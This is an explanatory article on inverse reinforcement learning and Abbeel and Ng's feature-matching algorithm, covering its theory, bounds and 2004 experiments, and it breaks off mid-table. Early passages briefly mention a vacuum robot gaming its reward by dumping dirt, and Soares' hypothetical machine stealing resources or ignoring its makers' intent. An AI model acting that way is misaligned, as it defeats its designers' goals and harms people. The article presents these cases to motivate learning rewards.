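# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from demonstrations

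## What problem does inverse reinforcement learning solve?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A reward function scores each situation an agent can be in, or each action it can take there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and a computer finds, usually by trial and error, a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. IRL reverses this process by starting with the behaviour and inferring the reward function. The term also refers to the methods for solving this problem.

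Highway driving shows why someone might infer a reward function from demonstrations instead of writing one by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed some of what a driver trades off: a safe following distance, room between the car and the curb, distance from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. A reward function for driving needs a weight for each of these to set how much of one is worth giving up for another. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could specify those weights with confidence. They conceded in a footnote that the reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as the driver's "personal happiness", but an algorithm can't use that description until someone expresses happiness as a function of where the cars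 are.

The reward in chess is easy to specify. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), gives it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and notes that programs trained on it by playing against themselves have surpassed the best human players. Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, so in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Based on their own work with robots and conversations with engineers in industry, Abbeel and Ng thought this was a serious obstacle to using reinforcement learning more widely.

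A poor guess at the reward can also do harm. In a well-known textbook example, a vacuum robot is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so it earns the most by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that for tasks such as grasping an object safely or keeping a language model polite, it is extremely hard to write a reward that only the intended behaviour can maximise. Learning the reward from examples of the task done properly is one way to avoid this problem.

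### The forward problem

The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abbeel and Ng write it as (S, A, T, γ, D, R). S is the set of states; on the highway, a state might record the car's lane and its distance from the nearest other car. A is the set of actions, such as steering into a particular lane. T is the set of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. D is the distribution that the starting state is drawn from, and R is the reward function. The discount factor, γ, is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later rewards count for less.

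A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average, over everything chance might do, of the discounted sum of rewards:

E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | π ]

The discount factor γ strongly affects how far ahead an agent plans. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, it counts less than 0.01% as much, and a driver with that discount factor would hardly consider anything beyond the next few seconds.

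Fix the starting state s, and the expected return becomes the policy's value function, V^π(s). The best achievable value in each state, V*(s), satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

In words, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state if the best action is taken. An action with no immediate reward, such as moving out early to pass a lorry, can therefore still be the right one. Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a policy with the highest expected return, given all six parts of the list.

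The discounted sum assumes that agents try to maximize their total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) adopt it in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, but they also give an example of a different goal, in which someone collects gold coins in a maze full of traps and receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the number of coins on leaving, or nothing if they never get out.

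### Reversing it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function R of a Markov decision process (MDP) from observed behaviour. The person or system being observed is the demonstrator, though the literature often says "expert", even where the expertise is doubtful. A demonstration is one recorded run of the demonstrator's states and actions. Given a set of demonstrations and the MDP without its reward function, which Abbeel and Ng write as MDP\R, the observer looks for a reward function that accounts for the demonstrations.

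In a large state space the observer cannot consider every possible reward function, so Abbeel and Ng narrow the search. They assume a known list of features, φ(s), each a number between 0 and 1 that describes something about the state, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The features describe what might matter to the driver, and the unknown weights w determine how much each feature raises or lowers the reward. A weighted sum can express any reward if every pair of state and action has its own feature, but then there are as many weights to learn as there are pairs.

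Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model and treat it as a function from rewards to policies, which IRL has to invert. In the simplest model, the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest expected return. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the demonstrator is trying to maximise some reward "without necessarily succeeding". Under either assumption, several rewards may fit the same behaviour, which is why IRL tends to be defined as inferring *a* reward function rather than *the* reward function.

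Most methods also assume that the demonstrator has correct beliefs about the transition probabilities. A driver who brakes hard at a shadow may want the same things as other drivers but be wrong about what is on the road. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred beliefs instead of rewards. There is little doubt that servers want to win the game, so the researchers could hold that reward fixed and infer what servers believe about the effects of serving in different directions.

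### Two reasons for wanting a reward

A machine can learn from demonstrations without any reward. One way is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to map states directly to the demonstrator's actions. The recorded states are the inputs, and the recorded actions are the correct answers. Abbeel and Ng found that most earlier work on learning from an expert took this form. One of their examples is Pomerleau's ALVINN (1989), a neural network that steered a vehicle.

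Apprenticeship learning means learning to perform a task as well as the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's own unknown reward. The apprentice can act quite differently from the demonstrator and still meet this standard. One approach is to infer a reward with IRL, then optimize it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

Writers use these terms differently. Abbeel and Ng use "apprenticeship learning" for any learning from an expert, while Rawat and Rust list it as another name for cloning. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on robots that learn from people, notes that there is no consensus on "imitation learning" either, and uses "IRL" for learning the reward and "imitation learning" for learning the policy. The narrow sense of "apprenticeship learning" is worth keeping because it specifies a goal without specifying a method.

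IRL can serve two aims, performing the task and learning what the demonstrator wants. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) proposed IRL both for acquiring skilled behaviour and for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Skalse and Abate likewise distinguish between learning a reward for a particular task and learning a representation of human preferences from raw observations of what people do. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis seek both the agent's preferences and a policy at least as good as the agent's own, judged by those preferences.

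The two aims call for different standards of success. Suppose a driver keeps to the right-hand lane because her exit is coming up, and an observer concludes that she likes that lane. A car trained on this mistaken reward will drive that stretch of road much as she does, which is good enough for someone who only wants the stretch driven, but not for someone who wants to know why she chose the lane. Abbeel and Ng aimed for performance, and their algorithm comes with a guarantee about it. They acknowledged that the algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's true reward.

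The most ambitious version of the second aim is value learning, in which a machine learns what people want instead of somebody writing it down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) illustrated the difficulty with the example of a very capable machine given the task of curing cancer. The goal as stated doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Soares thought that specifying everything people care about by hand is difficult if not impossible, so he looked for ways a system could learn it. He also warned that a machine could work out what its makers intended and still not act on it, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

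IRL is an obvious candidate for the learning part. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) presents it as a way for AI to infer a person's values from behaviour, on the assumption that the person acts effectively to get what they value. Despite the similar name, "value learning" is unrelated to the "value function" of reinforcement learning. A value function predicts how much reward will follow from a state, given a reward and a policy. Value learning concerns where the reward should come from, since a machine could compute value functions perfectly for a reward that nobody wants.

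### Where the idea came from

Control engineers studied the problem first. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman started from a control law, a rule that turns the state of a system into a control action, and asked which performance indices would make it optimal. A performance index is the quantity the controller is supposed to maximize or minimize, so it plays the part of the reward. Kalman gave a complete analysis only for linear dynamics, a linear control law, a quadratic loss and a single control variable. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits him with the first formulation of the IRL problem, under the name of inverse optimal control.

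Economists were inferring preferences from choices before IRL existed. Under the idea of revealed preference, what people choose from the available options is evidence of what they prefer. Skalse and Abate see IRL as related to this idea, but work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single decisions, while IRL deals with sequences in which each action changes the options that come next. Structural estimation in economics, which Rawat and Rust trace to the Cowles Foundation in the 1940s, tries to recover the preferences and beliefs behind observed behaviour. McFadden (1973) did this for single choices among distinct options, and Rust (1987) extended the method to sequences of choices over time, using MDPs.

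They usually made the extra effort to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody had yet observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had varied so little that past behaviour gave hardly any basis for predicting how people would respond to a different one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what car owners want, then used those estimates to compute what owners would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on fuel, could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

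Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page conference abstract. Its bibliography includes work on horse gaits, bee foraging and the econometrics of labour demand. Two years later, Ng and Russell stated the problem for Markov decision processes (MDPs) and gave three algorithms for it. Two require the demonstrator's entire policy, while the third works from a finite set of demonstrations, which is what an observer generally has. They tested the algorithms only on simple problems.

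Economists and machine learning researchers went on to develop much the same mathematics with little contact. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that econometricians had arrived at closely related formulas for the probabilities of an agent's actions "from a completely different analysis", and calls for more exchange between the fields. Rawat and Rust were still calling for more exchange in 2026.

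### A courier with three routes

Most of the difficulties of IRL appear in a problem small enough to work by hand. A courier makes the same delivery repeatedly, choosing one of three routes each time. Two features describe each route: whether it uses the motorway and whether it runs past the park. An observer records ten trips.

| Route | Motorway | Park | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, back streets | 0 | 0 | 1 |
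| B, motorway | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| C, park road | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Six trips in ten use the motorway and three in ten pass the park, so the courier's average features are (0.6, 0.3). The courier makes only one choice per trip, so the discount factor and transition probabilities don't matter, and we only need to find the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two features, with weights w₁ for the motorway and w₂ for the park, then route A scores 0, route B scores w₁ and route C scores w₂. Each weight measures how much better or worse the courier considers that route than the back streets.

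Behaviour cloning would learn only the proportions, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A dispatcher who needs a second courier to do the job equally well by the first one's standards needs to know something about the weights w₁ and w₂, as does a friend who wonders whether the courier likes the park. Both must also decide how to explain the mix of routes. If one route scored highest and the courier always took the highest-scoring route, all ten trips would have gone the same way. The courier may be indifferent between some of the routes, sometimes misjudge them, or occasionally have a reason that neither feature records. The weights an observer infers will depend on which of these explanations the observer assumes.

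## How does Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm work?

The dispatcher can train a second courier without working out why the first one mixes routes. If the second courier also uses the motorway on six trips in ten and passes the park on three, both earn the same average score, whatever the weights w₁ and w₂ are. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm relies on this fact. It searches for a policy whose average features match the demonstrator's, which is called feature matching, and it uses IRL as one step of the search.

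### Why matching the features is enough

The demonstrator's true reward is again a weighted sum of known features, R*(s) = w*·φ(s), with k features and unknown weights w*. Abbeel and Ng also assume that ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1 (the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1), so every reward lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so this assumption only fixes the unit of reward. The argument holds even if the demonstrator is bad at maximising R*.

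Substituting the weighted sum into the expected return of a policy π gives:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R*(sₜ) | π ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w*·φ(sₜ) | π ] = w* · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ] = w*·μ(π)

The weights come outside the expectation because they are the same in every state. This leaves μ(π), a list of k numbers that Abbeel and Ng call the policy's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, find the name somewhat misleading because each number is a discounted total over time. Suppose that one feature equals 1 when the car is in the middle lane and 0 otherwise, and that γ = 0.9. A driver who never leaves the middle lane has a feature expectation of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the largest value any feature expectation can take, 1/(1−γ). A driver with a 60% chance of being in that lane at every step has a feature expectation of 6.

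A policy may have to specify an action for millions of states, but its return depends only on its k feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return under every possible w*, even if they often choose different actions.

An exact match is usually too much to ask for. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose that some policy π̃ has feature expectations within a distance ε of them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, then limits the difference in return:

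|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε = ε

Here ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length, which never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, so ‖w*‖₂ ≤ ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1. The difference in return is therefore at most ε for every allowed w*, including the true one, so the observer doesn't need to identify the true w*. This leaves the geometric problem of finding a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of a given point.

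### The loop

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds a small set of policies one at a time, because there are too many to try them all. With five actions and a hundred states, there are about 10⁷⁰ policies that always take the same action in the same state. Abbeel and Ng assume access to a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find the best policy for any reward of the form w·φ(s), and they use it to find each policy in the set.

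The observer first estimates μ_E by adding up the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging over the m demonstrations. In practice, it cuts each demonstration off after H steps. If γᴴ = ε(1−γ), the omitted steps change the total by at most ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, 22 steps are enough.

1. Pick any policy π⁽⁰⁾ and compute its feature expectations μ⁽⁰⁾, or estimate them by simulation.
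2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin. The margin is the demonstrator's lead over the closest rival: t = max_w min_j w·(μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾).
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Treat w·φ(s) as the reward and solve the MDP for the best policy.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the set and return to step 2.

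Step 2 is the IRL step, which Abbeel and Ng describe as a guess at the reward the demonstrator is optimising. The guess depends heavily on the earlier policies. If the first policy keeps hitting other cars, the weights will mainly penalise collisions. The next policy might then avoid collisions by driving on the grass, and the new weights would penalise grass. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) more precisely calls such a weight vector a "witness", because it describes the reward that most clearly distinguishes a policy from the demonstrations. A witness can be useful to the search even if it doesn't resemble w*.

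Step 2 is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest points on each side. Here one group is μ_E alone, and the other is the feature expectations of the policies found so far. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards μ_E, so any support-vector-machine solver can carry out the step. The limit on the length of w makes the step a quadratic program, whereas Ng and Russell could use linear programs in 2000.

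The algorithm stops when t ≤ ε because, for any allowed weights, at least one policy in the set then has a return no more than ε below the demonstrator's. Such a policy therefore exists for the true weights, but the observer doesn't know those weights and so can't identify that policy.

### From a set of policies to one

Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. The first is to have a person test the policies and choose an acceptable one. The person needs to test at most k + 1 policies because, by Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of a set of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them.

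The second way needs no human judgment. The weighted averages Σλᵢμ⁽ⁱ⁾ of the points μ⁽⁰⁾, μ⁽¹⁾, …, with non-negative weights λᵢ that add up to 1, fill a region called the convex hull. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The margin t in step 2 equals the distance from μ_E to this region, so when the loop stops, some weighted average lies within ε of μ_E. A second quadratic program finds the weights that give the closest one.

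To get a policy with those feature expectations, the apprentice picks policy i with probability λᵢ at the start of each run and follows it to the end. Averaged over many runs, its feature expectations equal the weighted average, but any single run can look quite unlike the demonstrator. For example, if the demonstrator spends half of each journey in the left lane and half in the right, an even mixture of a policy that always drives in the left lane and one that always drives in the right lane will match the demonstrator on average.

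Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to replace any such mixture with a single policy that chooses its action from the current state alone. Let xʲ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy j takes action a in state s. The replacement policy takes action a in state s with probability

π̂(a | s) = Σⱼ λⱼ xʲ(s, a) / Σ_b Σⱼ λⱼ xʲ(s, b)

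The single policy visits each state-action pair exactly as often as the mixture does, after discounting, so it earns the same return under any reward. But computing the visit counts is practical only in an MDP of moderate size.

### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng's second version of the algorithm doesn't need a support-vector-machine solver inside the loop. It keeps track of a single point, μ̄, in place of the whole convex hull. Each time the solver returns a new policy with feature expectations μ, the method draws a line from μ̄ to μ and moves μ̄ to the point on that line nearest μ_E:

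α = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖₂²

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ − μ̄)

The next weights are the vector from the new point to the target, w = μ_E − μ̄, and t is the length of that vector. The rest of the loop stays the same.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognised this as an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, published in 1956, which minimises a convex function over a convex set. Here the set contains every vector of feature expectations that some policy or mixture of policies can achieve, and the function is half the squared distance to μ_E. Finding the nearest point directly would mean working out all the set's corners, which can be as numerous as the policies. The Frank–Wolfe method only has to find the corner furthest in a given direction, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do. Zahavy and colleagues note that optimisation researchers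 call such methods "projection-free", although Abbeel and Ng called theirs the "projection" method.

The connection also removes the need for the quadratic program that computes the mixture at the end of the 2004 version. Zahavy and colleagues instead update the mixture probabilities with the same α at every step, so the mixture is ready when the loop stops. When the target is estimated by averaging a few demonstrations, it may be a point that no policy can reach. In that case, α can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which would give some policy a negative probability, so they clip α to that range.

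### The courier, by feature matching

The courier makes one choice per trip, so each route's feature expectations are simply its features: (0, 0) for the back streets (A), (1, 0) for the motorway (B) and (0, 1) for the park road (C). The target is (0.6, 0.3). Starting from A, the projection method goes through these steps:

| Iteration | Current point μ̄ | Distance to target | Weights | Best route |
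|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.671 | (0.6, 0.3) | B |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.300 | (0, 0.3) | C |
| 3 | (0.468, 0.221) | 0.154 | (0.132, 0.079) | B |
| 4 | (0.553, 0.185) | 0.124 | (0.047, 0.115) | C |

Under the first weights, A scores 0, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.3, so the solver picks B. The line from A to B passes closest to the target at (0.6, 0). That point matches the target on motorway use and falls short only on the park, so the next weights are (0, 0.3), and the solver picks C.

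All three routes are now in the set, and the mixture 0.1A + 0.6B + 0.3C matches the target exactly. The target lies inside the triangle formed by the three routes, so the margin is zero and the max-margin version would stop here. The projection method keeps only one point, so it continues alternating between B and C, getting closer each time, until the distance falls below ε.

The dispatcher now has a second courier who takes the three routes in the same proportions as the first. Behaviour cloning would have produced the same result, because with three routes and two features only one set of proportions matches the first courier's averages. If there were a fourth route, D, that used the motorway and also passed the park, other proportions would match too. A courier who takes A on four trips in ten, B on three and D on three also averages (0.6, 0.3), and does the job equally well by the first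 courier's standards despite using a route the first never took.

The friend who wonders whether the courier likes the park can't learn the answer from this algorithm. The loop produced several sets of weights, but a courier optimising the first set would take the motorway on every trip, and one optimising the second would pass the park on every trip. For the observed mixture of routes to be optimal, all three routes must have the same score. Route A scores 0, so B and C must also score 0, which forces w₁ = w₂ = 0. Every behaviour is optimal under that reward, so it contains no information about the courier's preferences, even though the algorithm matched the courier's behaviour perfectly.

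The single trip through the back streets causes this. If the courier had taken the motorway seven times, the park road three times and never the back streets, the target would have been (0.7, 0.3), on the edge of the triangle between B and C. Any equal positive weights, such as (0.5, 0.5), would then make the mixture optimal, and the friend would learn that the courier prefers either road to the back streets. In larger problems too, a demonstrator who is optimal for some informative reward has feature expectations on the boundary of the achievable set, and a point in the interior is optimal only if w = 0. Later methods extract informative weights from the original ten trips by assuming that the courier takes better routes more often, but not always.

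Abbeel and Ng called one step of the loop an IRL step, but they wrote that "our algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". Zahavy and colleagues distinguish apprenticeship learning, which seeks a policy that does as well as the demonstrator under the least favourable weights, from IRL, which seeks weights under which no policy does noticeably better than the demonstrator. The weights w = 0 always meet the IRL condition. An algorithm can find a good policy without finding useful weights.

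Feature matching also reproduces the demonstrator's failings. Suppose the courier's true weights are (0.5, 0.2). The observed mixture earns 0.36 per trip, and so does the second courier, although taking the motorway every time would earn 0.5. Syed and Schapire noted that an apprentice trained this way does nearly as well as the demonstrator but also "almost as badly". Their own algorithm can do better if the observer knows in advance that more of each feature is good. With that knowledge, the dispatcher could split the courier's back-street trips evenly between the other two roads, giving (0.65, 0.35). The second courier would then earn 0.05 more per trip than the first for any non-negative weights that add up to 1.

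### How many iterations it takes

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem shows that the loop always ends, and reasonably soon. For any ε > 0, both versions stop with t ≤ ε after at most

n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

iterations. The O hides a constant factor.

The proof follows one iteration of the projection method. Let d be the distance from the current point μ̄ to the target μ_E. The solver returns the best policy for the weights μ_E − μ̄, and the demonstrator's own policy was among the candidates, so the new policy scores at least as high as the demonstrator under those weights. Geometrically, the new policy's point lies level with μ_E or beyond it, in the direction of the arrow from μ̄ to μ_E. A line from μ̄ to the new point must therefore pass closer to μ_E than μ̄ is. How much closer depends on how far off to the side the new point lies, and it can't lie further away than √k/(1−γ),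 since every feature expectation is between 0 and 1/(1−γ). In the worst case, the new distance is

d · √( k / (k + (1−γ)²d²) )

While the distance d is greater than ε, each iteration shrinks it by at least a fixed proportion. The theorem follows from counting how many such reductions it takes to bring d from √k/(1−γ) down to ε. The max-margin version does at least as well because it moves to the nearest point in the whole convex hull, not just on one line.

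The conference version of the proof has a small error in the lemma about a single iteration. The lemma uses k/(1−γ) for the largest possible distance, which would make the number of iterations grow with k². Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, restate the lemma with √k, which gives the rate in the theorem. Their analysis also allows for a solver that returns only a nearly optimal policy, provided its shortfall is smaller than ε². An apprentice therefore needs a solver accurate to better than 0.01 to come within 0.1 of the demonstrator.

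The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow. Suppose there are 15 features, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. The best possible return is then 10, so ε = 1 allows the apprentice to fall short of the expert by a tenth of that. The distance starts at no more than 38.7, and each iteration is guaranteed to remove only about 0.03% of what remains, so reaching ε could take about 11,000 iterations, each of which requires solving an MDP. Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for only 30 iterations, so convergence is evidently much faster than this in the usual case.

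Zahavy and colleagues later used the standard analysis of the Frank–Wolfe method to remove the logarithm from the bound, which lowers it to about 6,000 iterations for the same driving problem. They also modified the algorithm so that it can take "away steps", which reduce the probability of policies that entered the mixture early and no longer help. The number of iterations then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The modified version converged faster in their experiments on a small grid and a driving simulator. However, its theoretical speed depends on a geometric property of the achievable set, and they left open how to bound that property from the details of the MDP, so nobody can work out the number of iterations in advance.

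Syed and Schapire reduced the iteration bound's dependence on the number of features, k, from k log k to log k. When ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, both bounds are about 11,000 iterations with 15 features. With 150 features, theirs is about 20,000, compared with 144,000 for the original.

### How many demonstrations it takes

The first theorem treats μ_E as known exactly, but an observer has only an average over m demonstrations. By the second theorem, the algorithm will with probability at least 1 − δ output a policy within ε of the demonstrator's return, for any true reward that meets the assumptions, provided that

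m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

Abbeel and Ng split the permitted error ε equally between the estimate and the loop. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of m independent, bounded measurements lies far from its true value, and this limit falls exponentially as m grows. They apply it to each of the k features and add up the chances of failure. If every feature's estimate is within ε/(2√k) of its true value, the whole vector is within ε/2. The loop then finds a policy within ε/2 of the estimate, so the total error is at most ε.

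For k = 15, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 30/0.01 = 3,000 and the logarithm of 600 is about 6.4, so the theorem's bound is about 19,200 demonstrations. Halving ε would quadruple that number. The bound depends on ε and γ only through ε(1−γ), which is the permitted shortfall as a fraction of the best possible return. Raising γ to 0.99 while keeping ε = 1 would multiply the bound by a hundred, because the best possible return rises from 10 to 100 and the permitted shortfall drops from 10% of it to 1%.

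The theorem's 19,200 drives are always sufficient, even if the demonstrator's features vary as much between runs as the limits allow. Far fewer can be enough in practice, and in 2004 a single two-minute drive conveyed a driving style. According to a set of lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's work, the number of demonstrations in the formula doesn't depend on the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. This independence is more useful than the number itself, and a learner that copies actions state by state doesn't have it.

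Even the factor k may be unnecessary. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the return can't exceed the error in the worst-estimated feature, and requiring the whole vector to be accurate in Euclidean distance is stricter than necessary. Syed and Schapire proved a bound for their own algorithm in which k appears only inside the logarithm, and after corresponding with Abbeel they believed that it held for the projection method too. Their bound still requires about 11,500 demonstrations for 15 features. Going from 15 to 150 features raises that number by only about a third, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows almost fourteenfold.

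### When the features are wrong

Both theorems assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If it isn't, Abbeel and Ng write it as R*(s) = w*·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the best weighted sum's error in state s. They state that the apprentice's extra loss is at most proportional to the largest such error. Syed and Schapire give the constant for their own algorithm as 2/(1−γ). On a scale where rewards go up to 1, an error of up to 0.05 in each state can add up to 0.05/(1−γ) over a whole run, and it can raise the demonstrator's total by that much while lowering the apprentice's by the same amount. With γ = 0.9, the extra loss can therefore reach 1, doubling the shortfall that the earlier example allowed.

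The algorithm cannot detect that a relevant feature is missing. Suppose the courier enjoys the park road in dry weather and avoids it in the rain, but neither feature records the weather. A second courier who takes the park road on three trips in ten, all of them wet, would match the first courier's feature expectations exactly and get none of the enjoyment, yet the algorithm would compute a distance of zero. A longer list of features makes such gaps less likely, but it also raises the number of demonstrations and iterations that the theorems require.

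The units of the features also matter. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) argue that the performance guarantee holds only if the features have the same scale in the algorithm as in the true reward. Dividing a feature by 100 makes it easier to match within ε, but its true weight must then be 100 times larger to leave the reward unchanged, so a small mismatch can become a large loss. This doesn't contradict the theorems, since such a weight would break the rule that ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on that rule. In their sailing test problem, one of the six true weights was −100,000 and the other five were between −1 and −4. Scaling all six down to satisfy the rule shrinks those five to a few hundred-thousandths or less, so ε would have to be tiny for the guarantee to cover any of their features.

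Neu and Szepesvári also measured the effect on small random grids with five features, comparing the max-margin method with their own, which adjusts the reward until the resulting policy resembles the demonstrator's. Mixing the features linearly raised the max-margin method's average error from 0.047 to 0.070, and adding random noise to them raised it to 0.247. The error of the best version of their own method stayed below 0.02 throughout. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they measured error as the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, which is what their method minimises. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can score badly on that measure and still earn the right return. This objection applies less to the noise result, because noisy features may no longer be able to express the true reward, in which case the return can suffer too.

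Abbeel and Ng considered their assumption fairly unrestrictive if the list of features is rich enough, and left the automatic construction of features as an important open problem. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* argues, however, that without privileged information there is generally no way to ensure that the features can express the demonstrator's reward. Its method therefore learns the features along with the policy, so the observer doesn't have to guess in advance everything the demonstrator might care about.

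## What did the 2004 experiments show?

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on two simulated tasks. The first was a grid with a known reward, so they could measure how much of the demonstrator's return the apprentice achieved. The second was a driving game with no reward, so they could only compare the apprentice's driving with the demonstrator's.

### The gridworld

The grid had 128 by 128 cells. At each step the agent tried to move in one of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time the move failed and the agent went in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 square regions of 256 cells, with one feature per region indicating whether the agent was inside it. Each region had a 90% chance of getting zero weight and otherwise got a random positive weight, so a typical grid had about six rewarding regions. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy for a discount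 factor of γ = 0.99.

In the first experiment, the algorithm received the demonstrator's exact feature expectations. The projection version, which avoids solving a quadratic program in each iteration, converged slightly faster than the max-margin version.

They then estimated the feature expectations from sets of one to 100,000 demonstrations and compared the algorithm with three simple ways of copying actions. The first repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell where it had a recorded action, and moved at random everywhere else. The other two used a single rule for each region. One chose each action as often as the demonstrator had in that region, and the other always took the demonstrator's most common action there.

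Abbeel and Ng reported that feature matching came close to the demonstrator's return after "only a few" demonstrations, while the copying methods needed far more. Feature matching needed even fewer when they specified in advance which regions carried any reward. For the same 64 features, the sample-size theorem requires about 100,000 demonstrations to be 95% sure of coming within a tenth of the largest possible return.

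The two baselines with one rule per region never reached the demonstrator's score, however many demonstrations they had. To stay inside a rewarding region, a demonstrator has to step west near the region's eastern edge and east near its western edge, and a single rule for all 256 cells can't do both. These baselines did lead the cell-by-cell copier early on, because one observed action determined their action in 256 cells. The cell-by-cell copier isn't limited in this way, but it learns slowly because a run of a hundred steps visits at most 0.6% of the grid.

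The test suited feature matching in several ways. The true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features, and the demonstrator was optimal. The algorithm also had the true transition probabilities and an exact solver, neither of which the baselines used. Abbeel and Ng defended this by saying they mainly wanted to know how many times an expert must demonstrate a task. But they also used the true reward to pick the best policy from the set their algorithm returned, while each baseline produced only one.

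### Five ways to drive

In the driving game, the car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic on a three-lane highway. The driver could steer into any lane or onto the grass on either side, and sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features recorded the car's position across the road. The other ten recorded the distance in car lengths to the nearest car in the same lane, where zero meant a collision.

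One of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The simulator recorded ten samples a second, or 1,200 per demonstration. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations, looked at the policies it had produced and picked one. They judged that the chosen policy reproduced the style in every case.

The table gives the collision feature for the demonstrator and for the chosen policy, along with the weights that generated that policy. Abbeel and Ng published six of the 15 weights for each style.

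| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions | Largest other published weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nice: avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 | −0.0439 (off-road left) |
| 2. Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.2340 | −0.1098 (off-road left) |
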